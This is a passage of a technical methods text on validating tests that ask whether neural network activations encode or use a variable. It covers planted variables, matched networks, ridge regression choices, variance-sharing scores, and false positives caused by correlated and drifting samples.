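This procedure does not prevent the remaining output from using u as well. Even if u is unrelated to the label, the two may correlate by chance in the training data, and training may fit that correlation. The builder can counter this with a penalty like the one in *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025). For each input, the training procedure creates a source input that differs only in the irrelevant variable, copies the source's activations for a whole layer into the original run, and penalizes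 any change in the output. If no information bypasses the layer, the swapped run gives the same output as the source input, so the penalty makes the output insensitive to the variable while still allowing the layer to carry it. But the layer can also lose the variable, so the second output has to stay in place until training ends. If the builder deletes that output and continues to train the shared layers, they may gradually lose u.

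**One method leaves the variable in the input but makes it irrelevant to the label.** Ravichander and colleagues tried two versions of this. In one, they selected sentence pairs so that a property never varied. To hold tense constant, for example, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They reasoned that a network trained on these pairs could not use tense for the task. Yet probes decoded tense from these networks about as accurately as from networks trained on mixed tenses (82.8% against 82.9% for one type of network).

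However, keeping a property constant is weaker than making it irrelevant. A network trained only on past-tense sentences has never been penalized for changing its answer when the tense changes, so it might do this the first time it is given a present-tense sentence. The selection of sentences was also imperfect, since the automatic tense labels agreed with an existing set of labels only about 89% of the time.

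The other version avoids this problem by varying the property at random. Ravichander and colleagues generated strings of the letters a and b, and defined one string as following from another, the premise, if both began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place after the first letter in half of the strings. A network that let the c affect its answer would lose accuracy in training. In another dataset, they inserted the c only into premises that began with an a. The c still didn't help predict the right answer, but it was now correlated with the premise's first letter, which the network needs. A good encoding score for c could then come entirely from that first letter, so the test needs random insertion.

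The main risk here is that the network drops the variable. In the string experiments, probes decoded the c less accurately from networks with fewer hidden units, while accuracy on the main task stayed about the same. A small network may therefore lack the variable, or carry it too faintly to matter, when the builder wanted a network that carries it.

### Matched sets

The networks in a matched set differ only in the role of the variable. They have the same architecture, training data and random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. Without matching, if the networks that use the variable were also larger or trained on more data than those that only carry it, that might explain why a test was positive more often for them.

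With a known generator, the builder can make the label depend on both z and u for one network, and on z alone for another. The two networks then receive identical inputs with different labels. To make u absent, the builder has to generate the inputs without it, leaving each example's other variables unchanged. Removing a variable during training is less reliable. Ravichander and colleagues tried adversarial training, which penalizes a network whenever a second network can detect a property in its activations, but this did not fully suppress the property. It is simpler to generate a variable that never enters the input, like the umbrella sales in the earlier example, because this requires no new inputs or training.

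A network that uses a variable and one that only carries it are most closely matched when they are identical up to the layer under test and differ only afterwards. Every encoding score is then the same for both, so a test based on these scores gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them. Such a pair cannot show how the method performs when training has also shaped the earlier layers. To test that, the builder has to train each network in full and accept that the activations will differ too.

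Published comparisons differ in how closely they match their networks. The two versions of interchange training in InterpBench had the same settings apart from the strict penalty. Ravichander and colleagues had only 69,652 past-tense training pairs, compared with 392,702 in the full dataset, so they also trained comparison networks on an equally small random selection to separate the effect of tense from the effect of having less data. Rane and colleagues trained their skin-cancer networks without fixed seeds, so any difference between two of them may be partly due to chance.

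Networks trained from the same seed can still differ by chance, because changing even a few labels can send training in a different direction. So a builder needs several seeds for each role, and should compare roles within each seed before averaging. For their simulated images, Rane and colleagues used three seeds for each combination of generator and architecture. Three seeds are enough to reveal a result that depends on one favorable starting point, but too few to measure the variation between seeds precisely.

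### Checking the finished networks

A builder can check a network in three ways. The table gives the results to expect if no information bypasses the layer under test.

| Check | Absent | Carried but unused | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the variable alone in the input | activations and output stay the same | only the activations change | activations and output change |
| Copy the layer's activations from an input that differs only in the variable | output stays the same | output stays the same | output changes |
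| Compare accuracy on data with and without the variable's link to the label | no difference | no difference | usually higher with the link |

Changing only the variable requires a generator that can reproduce an input with everything else unchanged. The builder should record how much the network's output changes for each input, since an average can hide these changes. For networks that choose between categories, the builder should measure changes in the probabilities as well as how often the chosen category changes, because the probabilities can shift without changing the choice. Gupta and colleagues measured both. Their score for probabilities is 0 if a swap makes no difference, and 1 if it leaves the prediction as far from the correct answer as the network's prediction for the source input.

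Replacing a layer's activations shows whether the variable acts through that layer. In a hand-set or compiled network, the builder knows which part of the activations holds the variable and can replace just that part. In a trained network, the variable's location is usually unknown, but the whole layer's activations can be copied from one input's run into another's. If the two inputs differ only in the variable, the copy changes only what the variable had changed. If altering the variable in the input raises the output by 3 but copying the layer raises it by only 1, some of the variable's effect must be reaching the output by another path.

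The result of the check also depends on the replacement values. Gupta and colleagues trained their networks with values copied from other inputs, then repeated the check with averages and zeros. When they set each component to its average, only the planned components affected the output, but others also did when set to zero. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may not entirely follow the planned structure, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. A component may never be zero in normal operation, in which case the network's response to zeroing is weak evidence of how it works on real inputs.

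Comparing accuracy is the easiest check to run and the least sensitive. For the skin-cancer classifiers, Rane and colleagues found that the link between the lens and melanoma added 0.2 percentage points to accuracy when 10% of the melanoma training images had the lens, and 7.0 points when 90% did. A gain of 0.2 points on 2,459 test images is weak evidence that a network uses the lens, but the steady rise across the nine networks makes the overall pattern convincing. A variable can also affect the output without affecting accuracy, for instance by making correct answers more confident.

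The builder must not use the encoding score to decide which networks pass. If a layer carries u in a form that linear regression cannot detect, u will get a low score. Discarding the network for that reason would remove a false negative from the study and make the test look more accurate than it is. The builder should instead decide whether a network carries u by changing u and measuring how the network's activations and output respond.

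### How little influence counts as none

Trained networks rarely give an unwanted variable a weight of exactly zero. Suppose training had changed the example network's output weights so that the output was h1 + 0.1 × h2 instead of h1. The variance of the output would be 4.5 + 0.01 × 1.5 = 4.515, of which u would contribute 0.01, or about 0.2%. But u would still account for 10% of the variance of the activations, because the activations would not have changed.

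Whether this network uses u depends on the tolerance. If the builder counts a variable as unused when it accounts for less than 1% of the output's variance, the network carries u but does not use it. For networks with numerical outputs, Gupta and colleagues instead counted a swap as having an effect if it moved the output by 0.05 or more. If a builder applied that rule to u, replacing its value with the value from another input chosen at random, the output would move by 0.1 times the difference between the two values. The movement would reach 0.05 in about 72% of swaps, so by that rule the network uses u.

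The two rules give different results because one compares the effect of u with everything else that changes the output, while the other compares it with a fixed distance. A fixed distance makes sense when a change of that size would matter to someone, as with a drug dose. A share of variance is easier to apply across networks whose outputs have different scales. The builder has to state both the tolerance and the range over which u varied, because doubling the spread of u would raise its share of the output's variance from 0.2% to almost 0.9% without changing the weights.

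## Fitting and scoring the held-out test

An encoding test takes a table of world variables and a table of activations and returns yes or no for each variable. The researcher codes the variables as numbers, holds out part of the data, fits a regression on the rest and predicts the held-out activations. The researcher then scores the predictions, compares the score with chance and applies a decision rule. Each step allows several reasonable choices. An error rate measured on planted networks describes the whole procedure, so the validation has to use the same choices that researchers will later use on ordinary networks.

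### Coding the variables

A quantity such as pitch can enter the regression as it is. A category is usually one-hot coded, with a separate column for each value that holds a 1 where the value applies and a 0 elsewhere. If a researcher numbered three speakers 1, 2 and 3 instead, the regression would have to place its prediction for speaker 2 exactly halfway between its predictions for the other two. Separate columns also help with curved relations such as the earlier z² example. Cutting z into ten ranges and giving each its own column will recover most of the relation.

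Without a penalty on the weights, each useless column lowers the expected held-out R² by roughly the unexplained share of the variance divided by the number of training examples. In the example network, where noise makes up half the variance, a useless column lowers R² by about 0.5 percentage points with 100 examples and by almost nothing with 100,000.

The coding also affects how variables compare. Shen and colleagues got a consistently higher R² when they described speech sounds by the probability of every possible sound at each moment than when they marked a single sound. When they compressed their description of each word from 100 numbers to 25, the words kept on average about 57% of their measured contribution. With 10 numbers, they kept about 29%. A ranking of variables therefore partly reflects how richly the researcher described each one. Comparing the same variable, coded in the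 same way, across several networks avoids this problem.

### Splitting by independent unit

The training and test parts should not share a document, speaker or scene, because examples from the same source resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the variable. Suppose that the recordings come from ten speakers, whose voices account for half of the variance in the activations, and that the variable is a random number assigned to each speaker and is absent from the activations. If every speaker is in both parts, the regression can learn a chance relation between the numbers and the voices that also holds in the test part. With ten speakers, an unrelated variable accounts on average for a ninth of the variance between them, so the regression would score about 5.6%. Holding out whole speakers would lower that score, but recording each speaker for longer would not.

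Brain studies follow this principle. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) held out six or seven whole stories at a time, and *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks* (2026) held out the last scanning run of every session.

Researchers cannot hold out speakers when the variable is one-hot speaker identity, because the regression cannot learn a weight for a speaker who is absent from the training data. Shen and colleagues used a random 80:20 split that kept each speaker in both parts. Researchers can still hold out whole utterances or recording sessions, but balancing the speakers does not do this by itself. Builders who have an input generator can avoid this problem by drawing each input independently, so that each is its own unit.

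### Choosing the ridge penalty

Ordinary least squares picks the weights b that minimize the squared prediction errors on the training data. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights:

minimize ‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

Here y is one activation across all examples, X is the table of variables, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* explains that the penalty makes the solution stable when many variables are correlated, and even when there are more variables than examples. The model fits noise if λ is too small and predicts less well than it could if λ is too large. Because the penalty depends on each variable's units, researchers usually rescale the variables first, using averages from the training data only.

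λ has to be chosen using only the training data. *A 2D Gabor-wavelet baseline model out-performs a 3D surface model* (2026) divided its data into nine parts and held out each in turn. It split the remaining data into ten smaller parts, used these to compare 13 values of λ, and refitted the model on all the training data with the best value. If it had chosen the λ that scored best on the held-out part, it would have reported the highest of 13 scores on the same data, which tends to be too high.

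Some studies fix λ instead of searching for it. *Decoding and encoding models reveal the role of mental simulation* (2020) set it to 100, following an earlier study. A fixed value is simple, but its effect depends on the number of examples. Researchers who do search should repeat the search for each reduced set of variables, as Shen and colleagues did. Otherwise the reduced model uses a penalty tuned for the full model, and part of its lower score will come from that mismatch. Another option is banded ridge regression, which gives each group of variables its own λ. *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks* used it to fit 1,705 features describing a film's content together with 6,555 describing its motion.

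### Scoring the predictions

The main alternative to R² is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which ignores errors of scale. If a model's predictions are always twice as far from the average as the true activations, in the same direction, its correlation is 1 but its R² is 0. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) uses correlation to compare whole models and R² to divide the explained variance between sets of variables. It also replaces negative R² values with zero, on the grounds that a negative variance has no meaning. This is a poor choice for a validation study, because the held-out scores of an absent variable scatter around a value at or just below zero, and replacing the negative ones with zero raises their average.

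The researcher must also decide whether to score single activations or the whole layer. In the example network, u accounts for 1/1.5, or 67%, of the variance of h2 but only 10% of the layer's, and extra noise activations would lower only the layer's score. Scoring single activations is therefore better for finding a variable confined to a few of them. But it requires one test per activation, and in a layer of 110 activations, at the usual 5% error rate, about five of the 109 unrelated to u would pass by chance. A layer score is also better when training has spread a variable thinly over many activations.

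### Four scores on the example network

When variables correlate, researchers can divide the explained variance among them in several ways. With unlimited data and no penalty, the scores for the example network follow from its definition. Its ten activations have a total variance of 10, of which z contributes 4 and u contributes 1.

**The marginal score** is the R² from one variable alone. It is 40% for z and 10% for u. The best prediction of h1 from a is 1.2a, which has a variance of 1.44, so the marginal score for a is 14.4%, the same as the ordinary averages gave earlier.

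**The joint regression coefficient** is the weight of a variable when all the variables predict the activations together. For h1, the weights of z and a have to satisfy two equations, one for the covariance of h1 with each variable:

b_z + 0.6 b_a = 2

0.6 b_z + b_a = 1.2

The solution is b_z = 2 and b_a = 0. Each variable's share of the layer's variance is its squared weight times its own variance, divided by the layer's variance of 10. This gives 40% for z, 10% for u and 0 for a.

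**Unique variance** is the fall in R² when the researcher drops one variable. All four variables together explain 50%. Without z, a explains 14.4% in its place and u still explains 10%, for a total of 24.4%. The unique variance of z is therefore 25.6%, well below its true share of 40%. Dropping a does not change R², because a explains nothing beyond what z already explains.

**The Shapley share** averages a variable's contribution over all the orders in which the variables could enter the regression. In half of these orders z enters before a and adds 40%, and in the other half it enters after a and adds 25.6%, so its share is 32.8%. The variable a adds 14.4% when it enters before z and nothing when it enters after z, so its share is 7.2%.

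| Variable | True share | Marginal score | Joint coefficient, as a share | Unique variance | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 40% | 40% | 40% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| u | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| a | 0% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% | 7.2% |
| n | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sum | 50% | 64.4% | 50% | 35.6% | 50% |

The marginal scores count the 14.4% that z and a have in common twice, the unique variances leave it out, and the Shapley shares split it evenly. The even split gives credit to a variable that does nothing. Shapley shares also take a lot of computation, because an exact calculation needs a regression for every subset of the variables. The number of subsets grows from 16 for four variables to about nine quintillion for 63, so researchers have to sample them. *Feature Importance* (2023) concludes that Shapley values offer little beyond the simpler method of leaving a variable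 out.

Rane and colleagues point out that unique variance can shrink almost to zero for an important variable that has a close correlate. If the correlation between a and z were 0.99 instead of 0.6, the unique variance of z would be 0.8%, even though the network would be the same.

The coefficient matches the truth in every row of the table, but only because the data are unlimited. With 100 examples and a correlation of 0.99, the regression can hardly separate the effects of z and a, and its estimates for a are far from zero, some positive and some negative. Squaring makes them all positive, so they don't cancel when summed over the ten activations, and a's average share would be about 25%. Its unique variance on held-out data would still be close to zero. When data are scarce, unique variance is the safer protection against false positives, but it misses variables that have close correlates.

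A ridge penalty distorts the coefficients in another way. With 1,000 examples and λ = 100, the penalty changes the equations to:

1.1 b_z + 0.6 b_a = 2

0.6 b_z + 1.1 b_a = 1.2

Now b_z is 1.74 and b_a is 0.14. Splitting the weight between the two variables reduces the penalty, so the regression gives some weight to a, the absent variable. With 100,000 examples and the same λ, the weight of a falls to about 0.002. A builder who can easily generate data should use enough to make the penalty's effect negligible, unless the purpose is to measure the error rate of ridge regression on small samples.

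### Comparing with chance and deciding

Researchers estimate the scores that chance alone would produce by shuffling to break the link between variables and activations, then scoring again, many times over. The p-value is the share of all scores, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one. With 1,000 shuffles, it cannot be lower than 1 in 1,001.

*A 2D Gabor-wavelet baseline model out-performs a 3D surface model* shuffled the test data 10,000 times and scored the existing predictions against each shuffle. This is fast because it requires no refitting, but it doesn't account for chance variation in fitting the model. Shuffling the training data and refitting each time accounts for that variation but takes far longer.

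Shuffling must keep the independent units intact, just as splitting does. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) moved whole blocks of its recordings so that neighbouring moments stayed together. For a trait that belongs to a speaker, the researcher should reassign it between speakers, not between frames (the short slices into which a speech network divides a recording). The effective sample may then turn out to be small. With three men and three women, there are only 20 ways to assign sex to speakers, and swapping the two labels leaves R² unchanged, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1 however many frames there are.

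A low p-value is evidence only that a score isn't due to chance in the sample. With enough data, the marginal score of a would beat every shuffled score, because a predicts h1.

For unique variance, the researcher can shuffle one variable and leave the others in place, which keeps the number of columns the same. Applying this shuffle to joint coefficients can make an absent variable look present. A shuffled copy of a no longer correlates with z, so its coefficients are stable and close to zero. In the case with 100 examples and a correlation of 0.99, the shuffled copies would have an average share of 0.5%, against about 25% for a itself, even though a is absent. A builder who wrote the generator can prevent this error by drawing new values of a from the rule that links it to z, which preserves the correlation.

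The decision rule should combine a p-value with a minimum share of variance, because in a large sample even a negligible share can be far above chance. For example, a variable might count as detected if its unique variance exceeds both 1% of the layer's variance and 95% of the shuffled scores. The rule also has to specify the layer. A researcher who tests twelve layers and reports the best score should compare it with the best score across the twelve layers in each shuffle. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests is simpler, but it makes true effects harder to detect when the tests are correlated, as they are for neighbouring layers.

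### The Encoding Probe

Shen and colleagues applied their version of the method, the Encoding Probe, to BERT and three versions of the speech network wav2vec2. One version had only general training on audio. The other two were trained further, one to transcribe speech and the other to identify speakers. They used five sets of variables, describing the acoustics, the speech sounds, the speaker, the syntax and the words. They fitted a ridge regression on all five, then removed one or two sets at a time and refitted. They scored each fit by its unexplained variance, 1 − R², so the rise after a removal is the unique variance of the removed sets. The speech regressions used about 230,000 frames.

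In the general and the transcribing networks, removing the acoustics or the speech sounds from the regression reduced the explained variance more than removing the speaker did. Removing the speaker had the least effect in the transcribing network. In the top four layers of the network trained to identify speakers, the full regression explained most of the variance, but without the speaker it explained almost none. A decoder could still identify speech sounds from those layers well above chance, although the sounds accounted for a negligible part of the activity.

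In the experiments on language, the words contributed more than the syntax in all three networks tested, but removing the syntax always raised the unexplained variance. Shen and colleagues conclude that the networks encode syntax beyond what the words explain. This conclusion depends on how completely the 100 numbers per word describe the words. If the numbers leave out something that a label such as "noun" partly supplies, its effect will appear to come from syntax, just as the effect of z would appear to come from a if nobody had recorded z.

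Two controls tested the regression procedure. Shuffling a set instead of removing it gave nearly the same curves, so the smaller number of columns does not explain the results. Repeating the sampling of frames with ten other random seeds hardly changed the scores. Neither control tests causation, and Shen and colleagues state that their probe is observational and cannot establish a variable's role in a network's computation.

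They did not test the probe on planted variables. The closest they came was testing it on the network they had trained to identify speakers, where a high score for the speaker is expected. They also examined a second speaker-identifying network, which other researchers had trained on different recordings, and found that it looked much like the general network it was based on. They suggest that the unfamiliar recordings or the different training may explain this. Because we don't know how much speaker information either network contains, we cannot tell from the scores whether the second network's upper layers held less of it or the probe failed to detect it.

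### A transformer with 63 known variables

Cagnetta and Acevedo's list of variables is complete by construction. Their artificial language, the Random Hierarchy Model, generates a sentence by replacing one symbol with a pair of symbols, then replacing each of those with a pair, and so on for five rounds, which produces 32 tokens. Each of the 32 possible symbols can turn into any of eight pairs, chosen at random. No two symbols share a pair, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from a sentence to every hidden symbol that produced it. The 32 tokens and 31 hidden symbols make 63 variables.

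They trained a five-layer transformer to predict each token from the ones before it, until its predictions were almost as good as the rules allow. They then used ordinary least squares to regress the 768 activations at each layer and position on all 63 variables at once, with the variables one-hot coded. Their score is the joint coefficient expressed as a share of variance.

They justify the joint regression by partialling out. A variable's coefficient in a joint regression is the same as if the researcher had first predicted that variable from all the others, then regressed the activations on the unpredicted remainder. In the example network, the part of a that z cannot predict is 0.8e. Since e has no relation to h1, the coefficient of a is zero. Similarly, an activation that encodes only the first token of a sentence will correlate with the hidden symbol above that token, so a decoding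 probe will find the symbol there. But the symbol's coefficient in the joint regression is exactly zero, because the token accounts for the whole correlation.

The table shows where single variables dominated in the first three layers. The parent of a pair is the hidden symbol that generated it.

| Layer | Position in the sentence | Variable | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | odd | current token | 87–100% |
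| 1 | even | parent of the pair just completed | 89–99% |
| 2 | 4, 12, 20, 28 | symbol above the last four tokens | 98–99% |
| 2 | 8, 16, 24 | symbol above the last four tokens | 70–79% |
| 3 | 8, 24 | symbol above the last eight tokens | 83% and 90% |

Some variables persisted after the network had finished reading the tokens they cover. In layer 3, the symbol above the first eight tokens still had a share of 71% at position 9 and 42% at position 10, and it disappeared at position 16. Cagnetta and Acevedo had predicted that each layer would compute one more level of the hierarchy. Layers 1 and 2 fit this prediction well, but layer 3 already showed traces of the next level. Where it held several variables at once, up to about 45% of the variance was not a sum of separate contributions from the 63 variables. The shares also may not add up to the explained variance, because the contributions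 can overlap or partly cancel.

To rule out shares that arose by chance, Cagnetta and Acevedo compared regressions on 65,536 and 262,144 sentences. A variable with no real coefficient still accounts for about 31/P of the unexplained variance, where P is the number of sentences and 31 is the number of free weights per variable. Quadrupling the sample cuts this spurious share to a quarter, while a real share stays the same. They therefore reported a share only if it changed by less than a factor of two. This check takes less computation than a thousand refits, but it requires a lot of data and detects only sampling noise.

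The results of this experiment do not give an error rate, because they come from one language and one training run, and because what the trained network should encode at each position is mostly unknown, even though the hidden variables are known. The correct answer is certain in a few cases, however, because the network reads left to right. At position 1 it has seen only the first token, and the regression correctly gave that token 100% in every layer.

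A joint coefficient does not always show whether an activation depends on a variable, because it leaves out any effect that passes through another variable on the list. For example, if an activation encodes only the first token, the coefficient of the parent is zero. But the parent generates the token, so a different parent would usually have produced a different activation.

The regression also makes the opposite error. At position 31 of the last layer, it attributed 30.6% of the variance to token 32, more than to any other variable, although the network never reads that token and changing it would leave every activation the same. Cagnetta and Acevedo interpret such shares as predictions of what comes next, which is correct as a claim about information. The network computes its prediction from combinations of earlier symbols. The regression can only add up separate contributions, so it cannot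 reproduce those combinations and uses the next token as a stand-in. As a test for dependence, the result is a false positive that would remain however large the sample.

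## Measuring false positives

To estimate a test's false positive rate, a builder runs it unchanged on many networks that lack the property it is meant to detect and counts the positive results. For a test of whether activations depend on a variable, these are networks from which the variable is absent.

A test with a 5% significance threshold should, by chance, detect about one in twenty variables that the network does not use. Much higher false positive rates have specific causes, and researchers can build networks or datasets that expose each cause.

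### Counting networks

If a test's true false positive rate is 5%, running it on 200 networks will produce about ten false positives. The estimated rate will have a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. A count of ten is compatible with any true rate from about 2% to 9%. Reducing the standard error to half a percentage point requires 1,900 networks.

A test that produces no false positives on 60 networks could still have a false positive rate near 5%, because a test with a 5% rate has a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of that result. Ruling out a rate of 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 networks with no false positives.

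One layer supplies hundreds of activations, but counting each as an independent result understates the standard error of the false positive rate. Activations in the same network respond to the same inputs and share many features, so a variable that matches one of them by chance tends to match others. Suppose a builder tests 500 activations in each of 20 networks. The standard error would be 0.2 points if the 10,000 results were independent. But if results within a network correlate at 0.1, the usual formula for clustered data divides the 10,000 by 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9, which leaves the equivalent of 196 independent results and a standard error of about 1.6 points.

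If separate networks all process the same test inputs, paired with the same values of the absent variable, a chance correlation between the variable and the inputs can cause false positives in every network. The builder should draw new inputs and new values for each network. Since an absent variable requires no training, the builder can also test a thousand of them on a single network. This gives a precise false positive rate for that network but does not show how much the rate varies between networks.

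### Correlated variables

A variable that never enters the input can still predict the activations if it correlates with one that does, as the variable a did in the example network. To expose such false positives, a builder needs absent variables whose correlations with present ones are set in advance. Rane and colleagues used 85 of them in their ToyBrains experiment. Sixty of these each correlated with one of the 15 variables that influenced the image, twenty at 0.2, twenty at 0.4 and twenty at 0.6. Another 22 were unrelated to everything, and the remaining three influenced only the label.

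The experiment used 90 networks, one for each combination of six generator versions, five layer sizes and three random seeds. The generator versions differed in how much the label depended on the true signal and how much on the two variables that influenced both image and label. For each network, Rane and colleagues drew 500 test images and 30 of the 100 variables, and gave every method these same images and variables along with the label.

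They compared their method, ICON, with seven others. Four were the scores calculated earlier for the example network: the marginal score, the joint coefficient, unique variance (which they call partial R²) and the Shapley share. The fifth was a linear decoding probe. The other two were versions of the concept activation vector, a direction in the activations that represents a variable. Both score a variable by how consistently the network's output changes when the activations move along that direction.

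#### How ICON works

ICON first uses partial least squares to find the weighted sum of the variables and the weighted sum of the activations that have the largest covariance. It subtracts what this pair accounts for and finds the next pair. It stops when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance between variables and activations.

The second step divides the credit within each pair. ICON enters the variables, from the largest weight in the pair to the smallest, into a regression that predicts the weighted sum of activations. Each variable gets credit only for what it adds to the prediction beyond the variables already entered, so the one with the largest weight gets all the credit for what it shares with the others. A variable's importance is its total credit across all pairs, expressed as a share of the layer's variance.

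When every activation in the example network is rescaled to a variance of 1, the first pair matches h1 with 0.86z + 0.51a. Because z has the larger weight, it enters first and explains 89% of h1's variance. The variable a explains nothing more, so it is assigned no variance. The second pair matches h2 with u. With unlimited data, ICON assigns 8.9% of the layer's variance to z, 6.7% to u and none to a, which are the true shares after rescaling.

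This result depends on z being on the list; without it, a would enter first and receive 3.2%. The ranking rule is also only a convention. If two correlated variables both influence a layer, the one with the larger weight is assigned all of their shared part, and the other is assigned too little.

#### Results

Rane and colleagues examined the last three layers of each network. The table gives the distance between true and estimated shares, where 0 is a perfect match.

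| Layer | Activations | ICON's error | Lowest error among the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fully connected layer | 512 to 8,192 | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal score) |
| Second fully connected layer | 128 to 2,048 | 0.22 | 0.39 (unique variance) |
| Output | 1 | 0.15 | 0.14 (unique variance) |

For each of the seven other methods, 65–79% of the error in the two hidden layers came from the 60 correlated variables and the two variables that influenced both image and label. As the correlation between absent and present variables rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance assigned to the absent ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12 for linear probes and 8 to 16 for marginal scores, but only 1.0 to 1.2 for ICON. Growth like this is expected for marginal scores because, in the example network, a's score is z's score times the square of their correlation, so raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.6 multiplies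 a's score by nine.

Unique variance and joint coefficients did not grow with the correlation either. But even at a correlation of 0, they assigned absent variables 3 to 7 times as much importance as ICON did. Overfitting is one likely reason, since Rane and colleagues describe cross-validation for the probes but not for the regressions. When a regression is scored on the data used to fit it, dropping an absent variable always lowers R² slightly. With 500 images, the average drop is about 1/500 of the unexplained variance.

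Suppose the real variables explain 15% of a layer and 25 of the 30 variables are absent. Each absent variable gets about 0.17%, and together they get 4.3%, which is 22% of all the importance assigned. With 5,000 images, their share would be about 3%. In the experiment, unique variance also needed about 5,000 images to match ICON's accuracy in the second fully connected layer, whereas ICON's own error levelled off at about 250 images. As the number of variables grew from 5 to 100, ICON's error in that layer stayed near 0.20, while the other methods' errors rose to between 0.40 and 0.85.

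Unique variance did slightly better than ICON at the output. Rane and colleagues attribute this to multiple regression being well conditioned when there is only one activation to predict. That explanation is doubtful, because the regression uses the same variables and images for every layer, and its instability comes from correlations between those variables. A more important reason may be that the variables explain a larger share of the variance in the output than in a hidden layer, which would leave less unexplained variance for absent variables to pick up.

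ToyBrains therefore provides good evidence that marginal scores and probes give false positives for variables that correlate with causes but are not causes themselves. It provides less evidence about unique variance on held-out data, which averages about zero or slightly less for an absent variable. Scores from probes and concept vectors are not shares of variance, so part of their measured error in the comparison comes from the difference in scale.

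The experiment does not give a false positive rate for any method. An average importance of 1% for absent variables could mean 1% in every network, or 20% in one network out of twenty and nothing in the rest. If a variable counts as used when its importance exceeds 5%, there would be no false positives in the first case and a false positive in 5% of networks in the second. Measuring the rate requires setting the threshold in advance and counting the networks in which an absent variable exceeds it.

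### Samples that depend on each other

Two unrelated quantities that both change slowly will often appear to be related. Suppose someone records a child's height and the price of bread every day for a year. Both rise, so the correlation over the 365 days is close to 1, even though there was only one coincidence, which is that both went up.

*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) measured how often this error occurs in a standard neuroscience test for neurons that track an action value, the reward an animal expects from one of its choices. The researchers simulated animals learning which of two actions gave more reward, in sessions of about 174 trials. They then simulated 20,000 neurons that had nothing to do with the task. Each neuron's firing rate drifted, taking a small random step up or down on every trial.

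The test classified 42% of these neurons as tracking an action value, although none did. Chance should have produced about 10% (two tests per neuron at the 5% level). The test also detected 42% of simulated neurons that did track an action value. A positive result was therefore no evidence that a neuron tracked one, because it was equally likely for both kinds of neuron.

Doubling the number of blocks in each session left the error rate as high as before, and theory predicts that for randomly drifting neurons the rate rises with the number of trials. The test counts each trial as new evidence, so its significance threshold falls as trials accumulate, even though the neurons keep drifting.

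Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also paired real recordings with action values from unrelated simulations, which the neurons could not have encoded. The test was falsely positive for 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and 43% from rats' basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

#### The same problem in text and speech

Neighbouring tokens in a document and neighbouring frames in a recording are dependent samples too. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured how the similarity between a transformer's activations at two positions changes with the distance between them. In their network with 63 known variables and in Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, the similarity fell more slowly with distance in deeper layers. They attribute this to abstract variables that stay the same over long stretches of text.

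A test that treats tokens as independent may therefore have a higher false positive rate in deeper layers, at least for variables that also change slowly, such as topic. A researcher could mistake the increase for evidence that abstract variables emerge with depth.

Suppose an activation and an unrelated variable both drift, so that each correlates at 0.95 between one token and the next, and this correlation fades by the same factor with every further step. The variance of their measured correlation is then larger than for independent tokens by a factor of (1 + 0.95²)/(1 − 0.95²), or 19.5, so 10,000 tokens give about as much information as 510 independent ones. A 5% test that treats the tokens as independent will give a false positive about 66% of the time, whether it uses 10,000 tokens or 100,000.

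Shuffling a variable's values token by token does not prevent these false positives. The shuffled values change at random from one token to the next, so they almost never match the slow drift of the activations, and their scores cluster tightly around zero. The real variable easily scores higher, even though it is just as unrelated to the activations.

Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026), in *INTENSE*, used simulated data to test their tool for finding which neurons in a mouse respond to which behaviour. They simulated 500 neural signals and 20 behaviours, and linked each signal to one behaviour, so 5% of the 10,000 pairs were truly related. Tests that assumed independent samples found most of these related pairs, but only 6–13% of their detections were correct. A test that found all 500 true pairs, with 10% of its detections correct, would also have flagged 4,500 of the 9,500 unrelated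 pairs, a false positive rate of 47%.

#### Circular shifts

A better null distribution comes from misaligning the two series while preserving the order within each. A circular shift does this by moving one series along by some number of steps and wrapping the end around to the beginning. The shifted variable changes as slowly as before but no longer lines up with the activations.

Pospelov and colleagues used circular shifts of at least ten seconds, since a very small shift would leave the two series almost aligned. They then checked the test on three kinds of data with no real relation between neurons and behaviour:

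- recordings in which they had shifted the mouse's behaviour by a quarter to three quarters of the session
- neural activity from one mouse paired with the behaviour of another
- simulated neurons that responded to nothing

At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the test made 1.4, 1.8 and 0.8 false detections per 1,000 pairs respectively, which is close to the intended rate. Of the two checks on real recordings, the second is more convincing, because the first creates its unrelated data with the same kind of shift that the test uses for its null distribution.

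Circular shifts assume that the series behaves similarly throughout. A document with a title at the start and references at the end violates this assumption, because a shift may pair the activations for the title with variables from the references. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026), which describes a fast way to calculate all possible shifts, cautions that even using all of them gives a valid test only if shifting would not change the distribution of scores for unrelated series. The p-value also can't fall below one divided by the length of the series, which is 0.033 for a sentence of 30 tokens.

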